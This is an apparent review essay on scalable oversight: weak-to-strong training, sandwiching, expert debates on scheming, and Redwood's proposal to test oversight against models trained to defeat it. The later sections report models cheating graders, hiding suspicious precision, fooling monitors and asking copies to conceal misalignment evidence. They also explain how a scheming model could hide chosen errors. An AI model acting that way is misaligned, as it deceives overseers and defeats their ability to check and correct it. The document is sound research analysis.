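1. *Weak supervisor.* The researchers fine-tune a small model on half of the training questions, using the correct labels. This gives it some competence at the task, as a person with limited knowledge would have.
2. *Weak labels.* The small model labels the other half. It has not seen these questions before, so it gets some of them wrong. On the language tasks, each label is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the answer is correct.
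3. *Strong student.* The researchers fine-tune a large model on the weak labels. It never sees the correct ones.
4. *Strong ceiling.* They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do the task under good supervision.

The researchers then score all three models on a separate set of questions and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

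If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the strong ceiling 80, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

PGR is a share, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. Scores of 78, 79 and 80 also give a PGR of 50%, although the student has gained only one point. A student with a high PGR can still be unreliable. With scores of 60, 76 and 80, the PGR is 80%, but the student gets nearly a quarter of the questions wrong.

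The strong ceiling serves the same purpose as expert supervision in Cotra's recipe. It has the same limitation, since nobody could calculate it for a task whose answers nobody knows.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had learned to predict text but had not been trained further as assistants. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family, trained with a similar amount of computation to OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

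They ran the procedure on three kinds of task. The first was 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, which they converted into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best next move. The third, reward modeling, is the closest to the problem that motivated the work. It is the step in RLHF where a model learns to predict raters' preferences, here between ChatGPT responses.

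| | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which gave nearly 80% for GPT-4 under the smallest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Supervision in several smaller steps |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

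On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. In their summary, Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap when it learns from a GPT-2-level supervisor, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. The figure for plain fine-tuning is lower in their detailed results, where the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and GPT-4 as the student. Most of the recovery in that case came from the confidence loss.

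The trend on chess puzzles was less encouraging, since larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap for a given supervisor. Some large students trained by much weaker supervisors even did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning on puzzles. Burns and colleagues got better results by *bootstrapping*. The smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the final student. This is an old idea in alignment, where the hope is to align a slightly superhuman system and use it to help align the next. In preliminary tests, though, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

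Reward modeling gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues suspected that a model which has only learned to predict text doesn't have a clear representation of what raters prefer. They therefore first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad responses, without showing it the raters' choices. This also raised the strong ceiling, but PGR measured against the higher ceiling still rose by 10 to 20 points.

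Burns, Izmailov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ordinary RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work. In the peer-reviewed version (2024), they changed "will likely" to "may". The softer wording fits the evidence better, since the experiments measured how accurately the reward model predicted preferences and never used it to train an assistant.

### How the confidence loss works

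A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. In plain fine-tuning, it measures how far the student's prediction is from the weak label. The confidence loss adds a second term, which measures how far the prediction is from the student's own best guess:

loss = (1 − *α*) × distance from the weak label + *α* × distance from the student's own guess

Both terms measure distance with cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another. The weight *α* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The weak labels therefore dominate at the start, with the student's own predictions counting for more later.

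The student's own guess is its prediction rounded to yes or no. Suppose the weak supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, while the student gives it 90%. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down toward 30%. The student's 90% rounds to a yes, which counts as 100%, so with *α* at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%. The student can then keep disagreeing with its supervisor with little penalty.

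This helps if the student is right. If the student is wrong and the supervisor is right, the loss reinforces the student's mistake. The method therefore relies on the student being right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. That is plausible when the student is far more capable, and it matches the results. The loss gave its largest gains when the student was much more capable than the supervisor, and did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also failed to help on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

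The rounding poses another problem. Burns and colleagues set the cutoff between yes and no so that exactly half the examples in each batch came out as yes, because they had balanced the datasets that way. With other datasets, researchers would have to estimate the right proportion from the weak labels. Tasks such as writing essays or computer programs have no short list of possible answers to balance. The adjustment made little difference on most datasets but mattered a good deal on a few.

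Burns and colleagues also tried many established techniques for training on unreliable labels, including several that limit how far fine-tuning can change a model. Most gave no improvement. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

### Which mistakes the student copies

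With unlimited data and training, a student that fits the weak labels should end up copying its supervisor exactly, and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. But they needed the ground truth to find that point, so the result helps diagnose the problem without providing a usable way to avoid it.

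They also measured how often student and supervisor agreed. If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70%. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means the student is copying some mistakes. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit any pattern in the labels.

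The most informative experiments on this point are in the appendix. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features that a medium-sized model computes from science questions. When the weak supervisor used only some of these features and the student used all of them, the student could reproduce the supervisor's reasoning exactly, and it improved very little on the supervisor. They then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student removed the random errors and ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor.

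Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students, depending on whether their errors follow a pattern the student can learn. If a supervisor mislabels 30% of questions at random, most labels within any group of similar questions are still right, and a student that follows the majority will be right nearly every time. If the supervisor instead gets every question containing a double negative wrong, a student that can recognize double negatives will learn the mistake. Burns and colleagues confirmed this on three language datasets with several kinds of artificial error, all at the same overall rate. For example, students picked up errors on the longest questions much faster than a weak model's natural errors.

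Another experiment made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence to every question that stated the weak supervisor's verdict and asked the student for its own. Average PGR across the tasks fell to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original versions. The success on language tasks thus depended on the supervisor's answers being hard for the student to predict.

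### Where the analogy with human supervision breaks down

Human supervisors may be much easier for a strong model to predict than small models are. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and become very good at anticipating what people will think and say, but they get no comparable practice at anticipating a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues call this disanalogy *imitation saliency* and acknowledge that it may have inflated their results. A superhuman model trained on people's judgments might learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. The experiment that included the supervisor's verdict in the question was an extreme version of this situation, and it produced almost no weak-to-strong generalization.

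The other disanalogy they name is *pretraining leakage*. Before the experiment began, the student had probably read human discussions of similar questions, such as web material resembling the science questions. This amounted to human-level supervision, which may have made its ability unusually easy to draw out. On many of the language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on the full set. A future model could not read superhuman judgments in the same way, because nobody has written them down. It would have to acquire them by other means, such as reinforcement learning, and they may be harder to elicit.

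Burns and colleagues tested the effect of leakage with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right on 56.6% of the test images. The students were built on DINO models, which learn from images without category labels. One student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. A student built on a stronger DINO model reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42% even though it had gained almost twice as many points over AlexNet.

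The image test shows that weak labels can elicit an ability that a model acquired without any labels. It is weaker evidence about superhuman knowledge, because it used ordinary categories, such as kinds of animal and object, that people can see and had chosen for that reason. The image test therefore makes leakage a smaller worry, but experiments in the same paper support the worry about imitation.

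A related experiment in the appendix tested what happens when people can label only the easy cases, but label those correctly. The researchers trained models on chess puzzles that weak players can solve and tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on average, including on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

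Ansh argues that some subjects in which people can check the work well may be just as hard as those in which they can't. He suggests that designing secure cryptography might be as hard as AI safety research, although people have put much more work into cryptography. Developers could supervise a model closely on cryptography and hope that what it learns carries over to safety research. The model would have to generalize to a new subject, but not to a higher level of difficulty. Ansh thinks this is likely to be easier, though far from guaranteed. The chess result gives some reason to look for such subjects, since training on easy problems didn't help with the hardest ones.

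Like the sandwiching protocol, the weak-to-strong procedure lets researchers consult the ground truth while they develop a method. Burns and colleagues did this many times, but to limit the effect, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development. That makes it less likely that they tuned the confidence loss to the tasks they reported, but it doesn't show that researchers could have found the method without any correct answers.

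In addition to these disanalogies, they stated three assumptions. A pretrained model should have no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive its supervisor. The first systems that need such supervision should be only moderately superhuman. Finally, an elicited judgment should either stay reliable when used as a training signal or not face much optimization pressure.

### Later theory and the use of critics

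Since 2023, theoretical work has mostly tried to explain why a student can beat its supervisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a simplified model in which the truth, the weak supervisor and the student are each a direction in a space with very many dimensions. A model does well if its direction is close to the true one, and the supervisor's direction is partly aligned with it. A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which in such a space is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the truth. Yao and colleagues show that this student learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, and ends up worse than the weak supervisor. Pretraining helps by starting the student close enough to the truth for training on the labels to move it the rest of the way.

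Let *D* be the student's distance from the truth. Within a certain region around the truth, Yao and colleagues prove that training on weak labels pulls the student toward it with a strength of at least

*μD*² − *φD*

where *μ* reflects how strongly correct labels would pull and *φ* is a limit on how far the supervisor's systematic errors can distort that pull. The expression is positive as long as *D* is greater than *φ*/*μ*. A student that starts farther away than this gets closer, and then the guarantee runs out. What limits the student in the end is therefore the supervisor's systematic bias. This fits the appendix experiment in which the student removed random errors and kept the systematic ones.

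Yao and colleagues chose a type of problem known to be too hard to learn from scratch with the amount of data they allow, so the failure without pretraining partly reflects that choice. They note that other theoretical work finds weak-to-strong gains without pretraining in certain settings. They can also guarantee progress only in a tiny region, extending between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from the truth in the cases they calculated, although in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

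They also tested hundreds of checkpoints from different stages of pretraining in two families of openly available language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors. The ability appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on, and it tended to be stronger where the model represented the relevant concepts more simply. These results support the original argument that weak labels draw on something the student already has, and they show that the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models.

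If the supervisor's systematic errors set the limit, developers can ask it for something it is less likely to get wrong. Ansh had proposed several such hybrids. In one, a human rater compares two responses after a model has criticized both, and the developers train only on the comparisons the rater is confident about. The weakest supervisors of 2023 could not have been used this way, because a GPT-2-level model can label examples but cannot usefully criticize an answer or follow instructions.

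Small models have since become good enough to try as critics. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the strong model answer a question, the weak model comment on the answer, and the strong model revise it. The weak model doesn't have to be able to produce the solution itself, since its comment might only point out that the answer ignores one of the conditions in the question.

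On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, a critic that could solve only 40% by itself raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 50.5% to 52%. The gain was much larger on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the critic. The comparison model answered without revising, so the improvement could come partly from having a second attempt. Jin and colleagues also deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The strong model had 16 attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On IFEval, it solved 77.8% of questions alone, 88% with the harmful critiques and 90.8% with the ordinary ones, so most of the gain on that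 test evidently did not depend on good criticism. The quality of the critique mattered more on GPQA Diamond, where the harmful critiques removed the benefit entirely.

Jin and colleagues then used the critiques to train the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They trained the strong model to make the same word-by-word predictions without the critique that it made when given the critique. After each round, the improved model produced new answers for the weak model to criticize. The average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the last round.

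Jin and colleagues did not train a strong ceiling, so nobody can calculate a PGR for their method or compare it directly with the confidence loss. A more basic limitation is that the rule for keeping critiques requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. A weak supervisor cannot tell this on the tasks that weak-to-strong methods are meant for. The weak model no longer has to judge the answers, but training still requires another source to judge them.

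## The objection that the overseen model is not an opponent

Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments have shown that a weak overseer can get better answers from a stronger model than the overseer could give alone. The main objection to these experiments is that the stronger model was not working against the overseer. In the standard weak-to-strong procedure, the supervisor finishes labeling before the student starts learning, so the student cannot influence the supervisor or benefit from finding its blind spots. In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, people consulted an assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and had no apparent reason to mislead them.

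The milder version of this objection is that the experiments leave out the pressure an overseer faces when training rewards the model for whatever the overseer approves. The stronger version is that they leave out scheming. Models now cheat in tests often enough that the milder version is hard to dispute, but the evidence for scheming is less direct.

### Why fixed labels remove the pressure

Suppose a reviewer checks whether computer programs do what a customer asked for, and wrongly approves 2% of the faulty ones. In the weak-to-strong procedure, the reviewer marks a fixed collection of programs and a student learns from the marks. However long the training lasts, 2% of the faulty programs are marked wrongly. The student may learn to copy those mistakes, but it can't cause more of them, because it doesn't influence which programs the reviewer sees.

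Now suppose the model writes the programs itself, and training rewards it for every approval. Some requests are too hard for it, so every program it writes for them is faulty. At first the reviewer approves 2% of these programs, and training makes programs like the approved ones more common. If each round of training doubles the odds that a faulty program is of a kind the reviewer approves, the reviewer will approve about 40% of the faulty programs after five rounds and 95% after ten. The reviewer is as careful as before, but training has led the model to write more of the faulty programs that the reviewer mistakenly approves.

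RLHF works like the second example. Burns and colleagues left it to future work to test whether a reward model with a high PGR would hold up under reinforcement learning. In the best case, they wrote, a judgment elicited from a strong model would be robust enough to optimize against safely. At the other extreme, people might only question the model by hand, as an oracle, and use its answers to help build something more reliable. The fixed-label objection is much weaker against this use, because nothing is trained to satisfy the oracle.

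One experiment by Burns and colleagues did use hostile labels, which were wrong on exactly the questions that a strong model trained on correct answers got right with the most confidence. This tested how a student handles a misleading supervisor, so it doesn't address the objection, which is about students that mislead their supervisors.

The 2022 sandwiching experiment removed the pressure differently, by not retraining the assistant. The assistant's earlier training on human feedback may still have taught it to sound convincing, and this may have contributed to the participants' confident errors, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

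Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned if it does a task worse than it could, which it can do without working against anyone. But at least one optimist has cited their 2022 result as evidence that people with AI help can supervise a stronger, misaligned model.

Cotra's original recipe was more demanding than the 2022 experiment, because the non-experts' feedback was supposed to train the model.

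| | 2016 statement | Sandwiching as Cotra proposed it | 2022 sandwiching experiment | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The user or designer | Non-experts, with any help they can devise | Non-experts in conversation with the model | A small model |
| What the judge lacks | Time | Knowledge or skill | Knowledge on MMLU, time on QuALITY | Ability |
| Is the model under pressure to exploit the judge? | Yes, but reliable inspections counteract it | Yes, since the judges' feedback trains it | No, since nobody retrains it | No, since the labels are fixed |
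| May the model scheme? | Barely discussed | Possibly, but the projects were not designed to expose it | No apparent reason to | Assumed not to |
| How success is scored | True reward over all episodes | Comparison with a model trained by experts | Accuracy against an answer key | PGR, using ground truth |

The two later experiments had neither the trustworthy judge nor the pressure described in the 2016 statement. Cotra's recipe also has a weak judge but keeps the pressure, so an experiment that followed it closely would answer the milder version of the objection.

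### What an average score hides

The way researchers score these experiments makes the stronger version of the objection harder to answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether changes to a company's software are safe, and the test contains 10,000 changes. The weak supervisor judges 60% of them correctly, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 89%. The PGR is

(89 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 29 ÷ 30, or about 0.97

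which looks like almost complete success. The missing percentage point amounts to 100 changes that the ceiling model judges correctly and the student gets wrong.

Suppose also that 100 of the 10,000 changes contain a backdoor, and that the ceiling model catches all of them. A student with a PGR of 0.97 will miss about one of these if its extra mistakes fall at random, but all 100 if it deliberately approves them.

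Average accuracy is a reasonable score for honest errors, since the harm from random mistakes is roughly proportional to their number. A scheming model would choose its mistakes, and it might need very few. If it gave a wrong answer on just one of the 10,000 changes, its accuracy would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point, far less than accuracy varies by chance from one test to another.

If researchers scored the dangerous changes separately, the student that approves them all would get zero on that score. But researchers would have to know in advance which cases matter most and include enough of them in the test. Sandwiching has the same problem when its only score is accuracy against an answer key.

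A scheming model could also distort the ceiling, which Burns and colleagues take to show how well the strong model performs when it applies everything it knows to the task. If the model could have scored 98% but deliberately scored only 90%, even when trained on correct labels, the true share of the gap recovered would be 29 ÷ 38, or 0.76, but the researchers would still report 0.97. Training on correct labels should make it difficult for the model to hold back, so this worry is less serious than the hidden mistakes.

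### Wentworth on systems that only look good

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Cotra's proposal in 2021 with an objection that doesn't require scheming. He thought the most likely failure by far was a system designed to look good to its human supervisors without being good. In one of his examples, a person asks for a design for a fusion power generator. They would also want a design that nobody can turn into a bomb, but they don't understand their own wishes well enough to ask about it, so they have no hope of evaluating the design properly.

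Wentworth therefore expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to be useless at best and harmful at worst. It could do harm because a system optimized to impress its supervisors would also impress investors and other engineers, and the least sound projects would give the best demonstrations.

Wentworth made an exception for sandwiching, which he considered the most promising idea in the proposal, because experts check whether the result is good or only looks good. He insisted that training use neither the experts nor any data from them, and he expected many readers to miss this requirement. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasized it more. Wentworth still put the chance at 80% that a solution to sandwiching that works across subjects would first require major conceptual progress.

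Cotra accepted that Wentworth might be right that conceptual progress was needed, but she thought attempts at sandwiching could produce it. They also disagreed about incentives. Wentworth argued that making something that looks impressive is much easier than solving a hard problem, so most impressive "solutions" would avoid the hard part. Cotra answered that this assumed the problem was too hard for anyone to solve, when few people had worked on it and nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard.

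Wentworth replied that people had centuries of experience with very similar problems. A business owner knows roughly what they want from a contract but little about law, and their lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Sandwiching would succeed if together they wrote a contract as good as one by an owner who was also an expert in contract law. Wentworth thought the expert owner would usually do much better, and he had seen the same gap between product designers who could write code and those who couldn't. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, suggested that an owner who studied the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. That much study wouldn't be worthwhile for most contracts, but methods like iterated amplification aim to provide the equivalent of all that extra thought.

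The contract example sets a high standard because the pair has to match the expert, and participants in the 2022 experiment fell well short of that. Zhou and colleagues' test with hidden website requirements is closer to the contract problem, and improvement was also only partial. These results are compatible with both Wentworth's pessimism and Cotra's hope that people will get better with practice.

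The 2022 experiment and weak-to-strong training both scored results against ground truth, so they would have exposed a system that merely looked good. But neither trained a system on the weak judge's approval, so that failure had little chance to occur.

### Yudkowsky and Hubinger on lessons from weak systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky approved a summary of his position as "cautious relative optimism", meaning that he was more optimistic about the proposal than about most other work outside his institute. He said the interesting problem in sandwiching was how to use a system that is good at finding persuasive outputs without letting it fool the people who judge them. Researchers could practice on people who are easy to fool and have people who are harder to fool check the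 results.

He attached conditions to this. The researchers must not try too many times, since a method that passes the check on the fiftieth attempt may have passed by luck. The system must also be too weak to fool the checkers, and it must not anticipate that they exist. A system that expects checkers might behave well for them, and researchers would then learn little from the check about how it treats everyone else.

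Cotra had argued that a successful method would probably carry over to stronger systems. If the same kind of help worked in several subjects, and for supervisors at several levels of ability, she saw no particular reason for it to fail once a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Yudkowsky replied that it might fail if the experiment had used an AI that couldn't model human psychology in detail, or had applied much less optimization than later systems would. It might also fail if the experiment had tested the AI in the same kind of situation it was trained in, because a system much smarter than people would change the situation by acting in it. He didn't think the experiments were useless, but he wanted researchers to list every condition in the experiment that the result might depend on.

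Cotra's argument is persuasive if only the gap in ability changes, because that gap can grow in small steps. Some of Yudkowsky's conditions could fail more suddenly. A model either recognizes that experts will check its answers or doesn't, and a method that worked with ten slightly different models could fail with the first one that recognizes this.

Hubinger expected ordinary training procedures to be simple enough that a good overseer could mostly avoid being fooled by them, even when training optimized against the overseer's tools. But he did not expect an overseer to cope with a model that was actively trying to deceive it. He thought that if a model was already trying to trick the tools for inspecting its reasoning, "we've already lost". He wanted to use such tools earlier, to understand training well enough that deceptive models never arose. Cotra preferred not to train against the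 tools at all, because training might select for models that merely looked good when inspected.

On this view, pressure is manageable but scheming is not, so an experiment without scheming omits the most important part of the problem. Hubinger's confidence that pressure is manageable depended on having a good overseer, though, and the overseers in sandwiching are weak by design.

Hubinger also doubted that practical projects would teach researchers much about alignment. He thought a team trying to get good medical advice from GPT-3 would have to do a lot of work specific to medicine, and he preferred that researchers work directly on getting the model to answer honestly. Cotra replied that a project on honesty could easily turn into correcting mistakes that people already notice, whereas the interesting challenge is to get something from a model that its supervisors could not have supplied.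 Hubinger said this made him more convinced that her proposal was good, though he still expected it to involve a lot of useless product engineering.

Cotra conceded that her projects were not designed to reveal the danger that concerned her most, the "treacherous turn", in which a model acts helpful during training because it knows it is being trained, then does serious harm once it is free to. She gave three reasons to pursue them anyway. First, no other practical line of research dealt with treachery directly either. Second, smaller and less dangerous treachery would probably come first, and researchers experienced with real models would be well placed to look for it. Third, she thought much of the risk came from more ordinary failures, including systems trained toward the wrong objective.

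Cotra later argued that a naive approach to training could end in a full takeover by AI systems. When a reader asked whether she had given up on sandwiching, she said she was still fairly optimistic. Her argument had deliberately assumed a naive safety effort. Sandwiching was a way to test carefully built versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, which she thought could make a significant difference.

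### Removing one disanalogy at a time

Burns and colleagues defended their experiment as a step toward a realistic one. Earlier research had studied either the supervision of superhuman systems, using theory and toy problems, or people supervising models that were not superhuman. The weak-to-strong procedure removed one major difference from the future problem by making the supervisor weaker than the model it supervised. Other differences remained, including the two they named, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage. They wanted later experiments to remove these too.

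Experimental research often studies one difficulty at a time so that researchers can tell what caused a failure. If they had started by combining a weak supervisor, training on its approval and a student that might scheme, they wouldn't have known which of the three was responsible for a failure. With fixed labels, they could trace a low PGR to the pattern of the supervisor's errors, as they did in the experiments with artificial mistakes.

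Burns and colleagues also met much of Yudkowsky's demand. They argued that researchers should list the assumptions their results rely on and test how much the results change when those assumptions change. They considered an experiment a good analogy only if its results don't depend on something that will stop being true. They listed the absence of deception among their own assumptions, which they did not consider valid by default. The absence of deception mattered to their plan for developers to draw out a pretrained model's knowledge and then use it to build a safe agent.

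The step-by-step approach works best, however, if each difference affects the result separately, and some may not. The confidence loss, for example, lets a student keep its own answer when it disagrees with its supervisor, which helps if the student is honest and more capable. Suppose instead that a scheming student gives a dangerous software change only a 5% chance of being dangerous, while the weak supervisor correctly gives it 80%. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student toward 80%. The confidence loss rounds the student's answer down to zero and, with *α* at 0.75, sets the target at 0.25 × 80%, or 20%, so the student can go on approving the change.

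A method that works best when the model makes honest mistakes could do worse than the ordinary method when the model is scheming. The original results don't rule this out, because they came from student models assumed to have no reason to deceive. Researchers have since trained deceptive students to study the question directly, and others propose testing oversight methods against models trained to defeat them.

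### Models that already cheat their graders

When Cotra and her critics had this exchange, they could only speculate about how models would treat a grader they could fool, but by 2026 there was direct evidence. METR (2026), a research organization that tests the abilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

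The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure. Counting cheating as success, as a grader that missed it would have done, raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to more than 11,000 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

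Other findings suggest that this was not limited to one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, deceived their overseers, or both. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating.

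Cheating in a test doesn't reveal how a model learned to cheat. The simplest explanation is that training rewarded similar shortcuts when graders missed them, which is what pressure on the overseer would produce. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But the models seem to understand what people want, and METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) concluded that they cheat despite knowing it goes against the user's intentions.

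A model is scheming only if its deception serves goals of its own. A model that knowingly breaks the rules to pass a task may have no goal beyond passing. Secure AI Now describes an incident that is harder to classify, in which an agent accidentally saw the correct answer and then deliberately widened its margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. The agent was hiding something from its overseers, but the incident doesn't show that it had any aim beyond getting the task accepted.

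Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes behavior much like what Wentworth predicted. Its author had not seen AI systems, or at least Anthropic's, tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. But on very hard tasks, their output was often extremely misleading because it exaggerated or implied that they had done excellent work. This output often fooled AI reviewers, which were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it. These reviewers were weak judges of work that looked better than it was, a situation that neither the 2022 experiment nor the weak-to-strong procedure included.

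The milder version of the objection therefore concerns something that already happens. The earlier results are still evidence about honest error, but the objection makes them a poor basis for predicting how well a weak judge would do once a model is trained to win its approval. The 2026 evidence also makes it harder to assume that sandwiching tests meet one of Yudkowsky's conditions for being useful, that the model shouldn't anticipate the checkers. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment and showing considerable awareness of its situation. None of this bears directly on Burns and colleagues' assumption about deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a finished product that can act as an agent. Their assumption was about models that have only learned to predict text.

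METR nevertheless found the overt cheating partly reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehavior this obvious, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the published account, though METR reported that the review changed none of its conclusions.

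METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test that shows how much depends on that written reasoning. A METR researcher posed as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models, whose notes the monitors can read, would find it very hard to fool them.

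This reassurance could disappear just as models seem to improve. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models show much less of this behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluation before release cannot distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that has become better at hiding it, and METR thinks that telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

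## The proposal to test oversight against models trained to defeat it

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed testing oversight by training a copy of the model to do harmful work that the overseer approves of, on tasks where researchers can check the result by other means. If they try hard and fail to train such a copy, the overseer can probably catch similar work from the original model, so researchers don't first need to find out whether that model means to deceive anyone. This test is more demanding than sandwiching, but it works only if training brings out everything the copy can do.

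### Searching for models rather than inputs

Researchers who test an AI system adversarially usually keep the model fixed and look for inputs that make it misbehave, such as a question that gets it to give dangerous instructions. Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed keeping the oversight process fixed and looking for models that make it fail, which they called *meta-level adversarial evaluation*. This tests whatever produces the judgments, usually people with help from AI, but not the reward model. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected reward models to have flaws, but thought developers could limit the damage by retraining them as the overseen model changes.

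They wanted oversight to be *locally adequate*, meaning that for a particular model in a particular use, it can identify when the model's actions would have harmful consequences, at least in cases where the model knows they would. The same reviewers might be adequate for a model's writing advice but not for its code, and developers would have to test them again with the next model.

This narrow standard avoids part of the disagreement between Cotra and Yudkowsky over whether a method that works on current models would work on much stronger ones. Developers would run the test on the model they are about to use, so they wouldn't have to extrapolate from a weaker one. Shlegeris expected most safety work to look like this once dangerous models exist, with researchers measuring their oversight directly and improving it until it passes. Because the test covers only the model it is run on, a pass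 today is no evidence about the models of five years from now.

### Failures that researchers can verify

If a harmful action gets past the overseer, evidence of it won't be in the overseer's own records. Researchers therefore need a *proxy failure* that is about as hard to get past the overseer as the failure they fear, but that they can verify in another way. Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave the example of a model that writes code for the data center it runs in. The real danger is code that secretly breaks the data center's security. The proxy could be deleting a particular file on a server that the model isn't supposed to reach. The hard part of both is getting access to the server, and a missing file is easy to notice.

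If the proxy is easier to get past the overseer than the real failure, the test will raise false alarms, and if it is harder, the test will give false assurance. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected good proxies to be easier to find for flagrantly harmful actions than for answers that are merely less helpful than they could be. They also assumed that people can imagine how a model might deceive them, even if it is somewhat smarter than they are, but expected this to stop being true eventually.

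A *red team*, meaning researchers whose task is to make the oversight fail, then trains the model. In the simplest version, the reward combines two scores:

reward = *α* × overseer's score − (1 − *α*) × true score

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1. When it is 1, training rewards only what the overseer approves, as in an ordinary sandwiching experiment. At lower values, training also rewards the model for scoring badly on the true measure.

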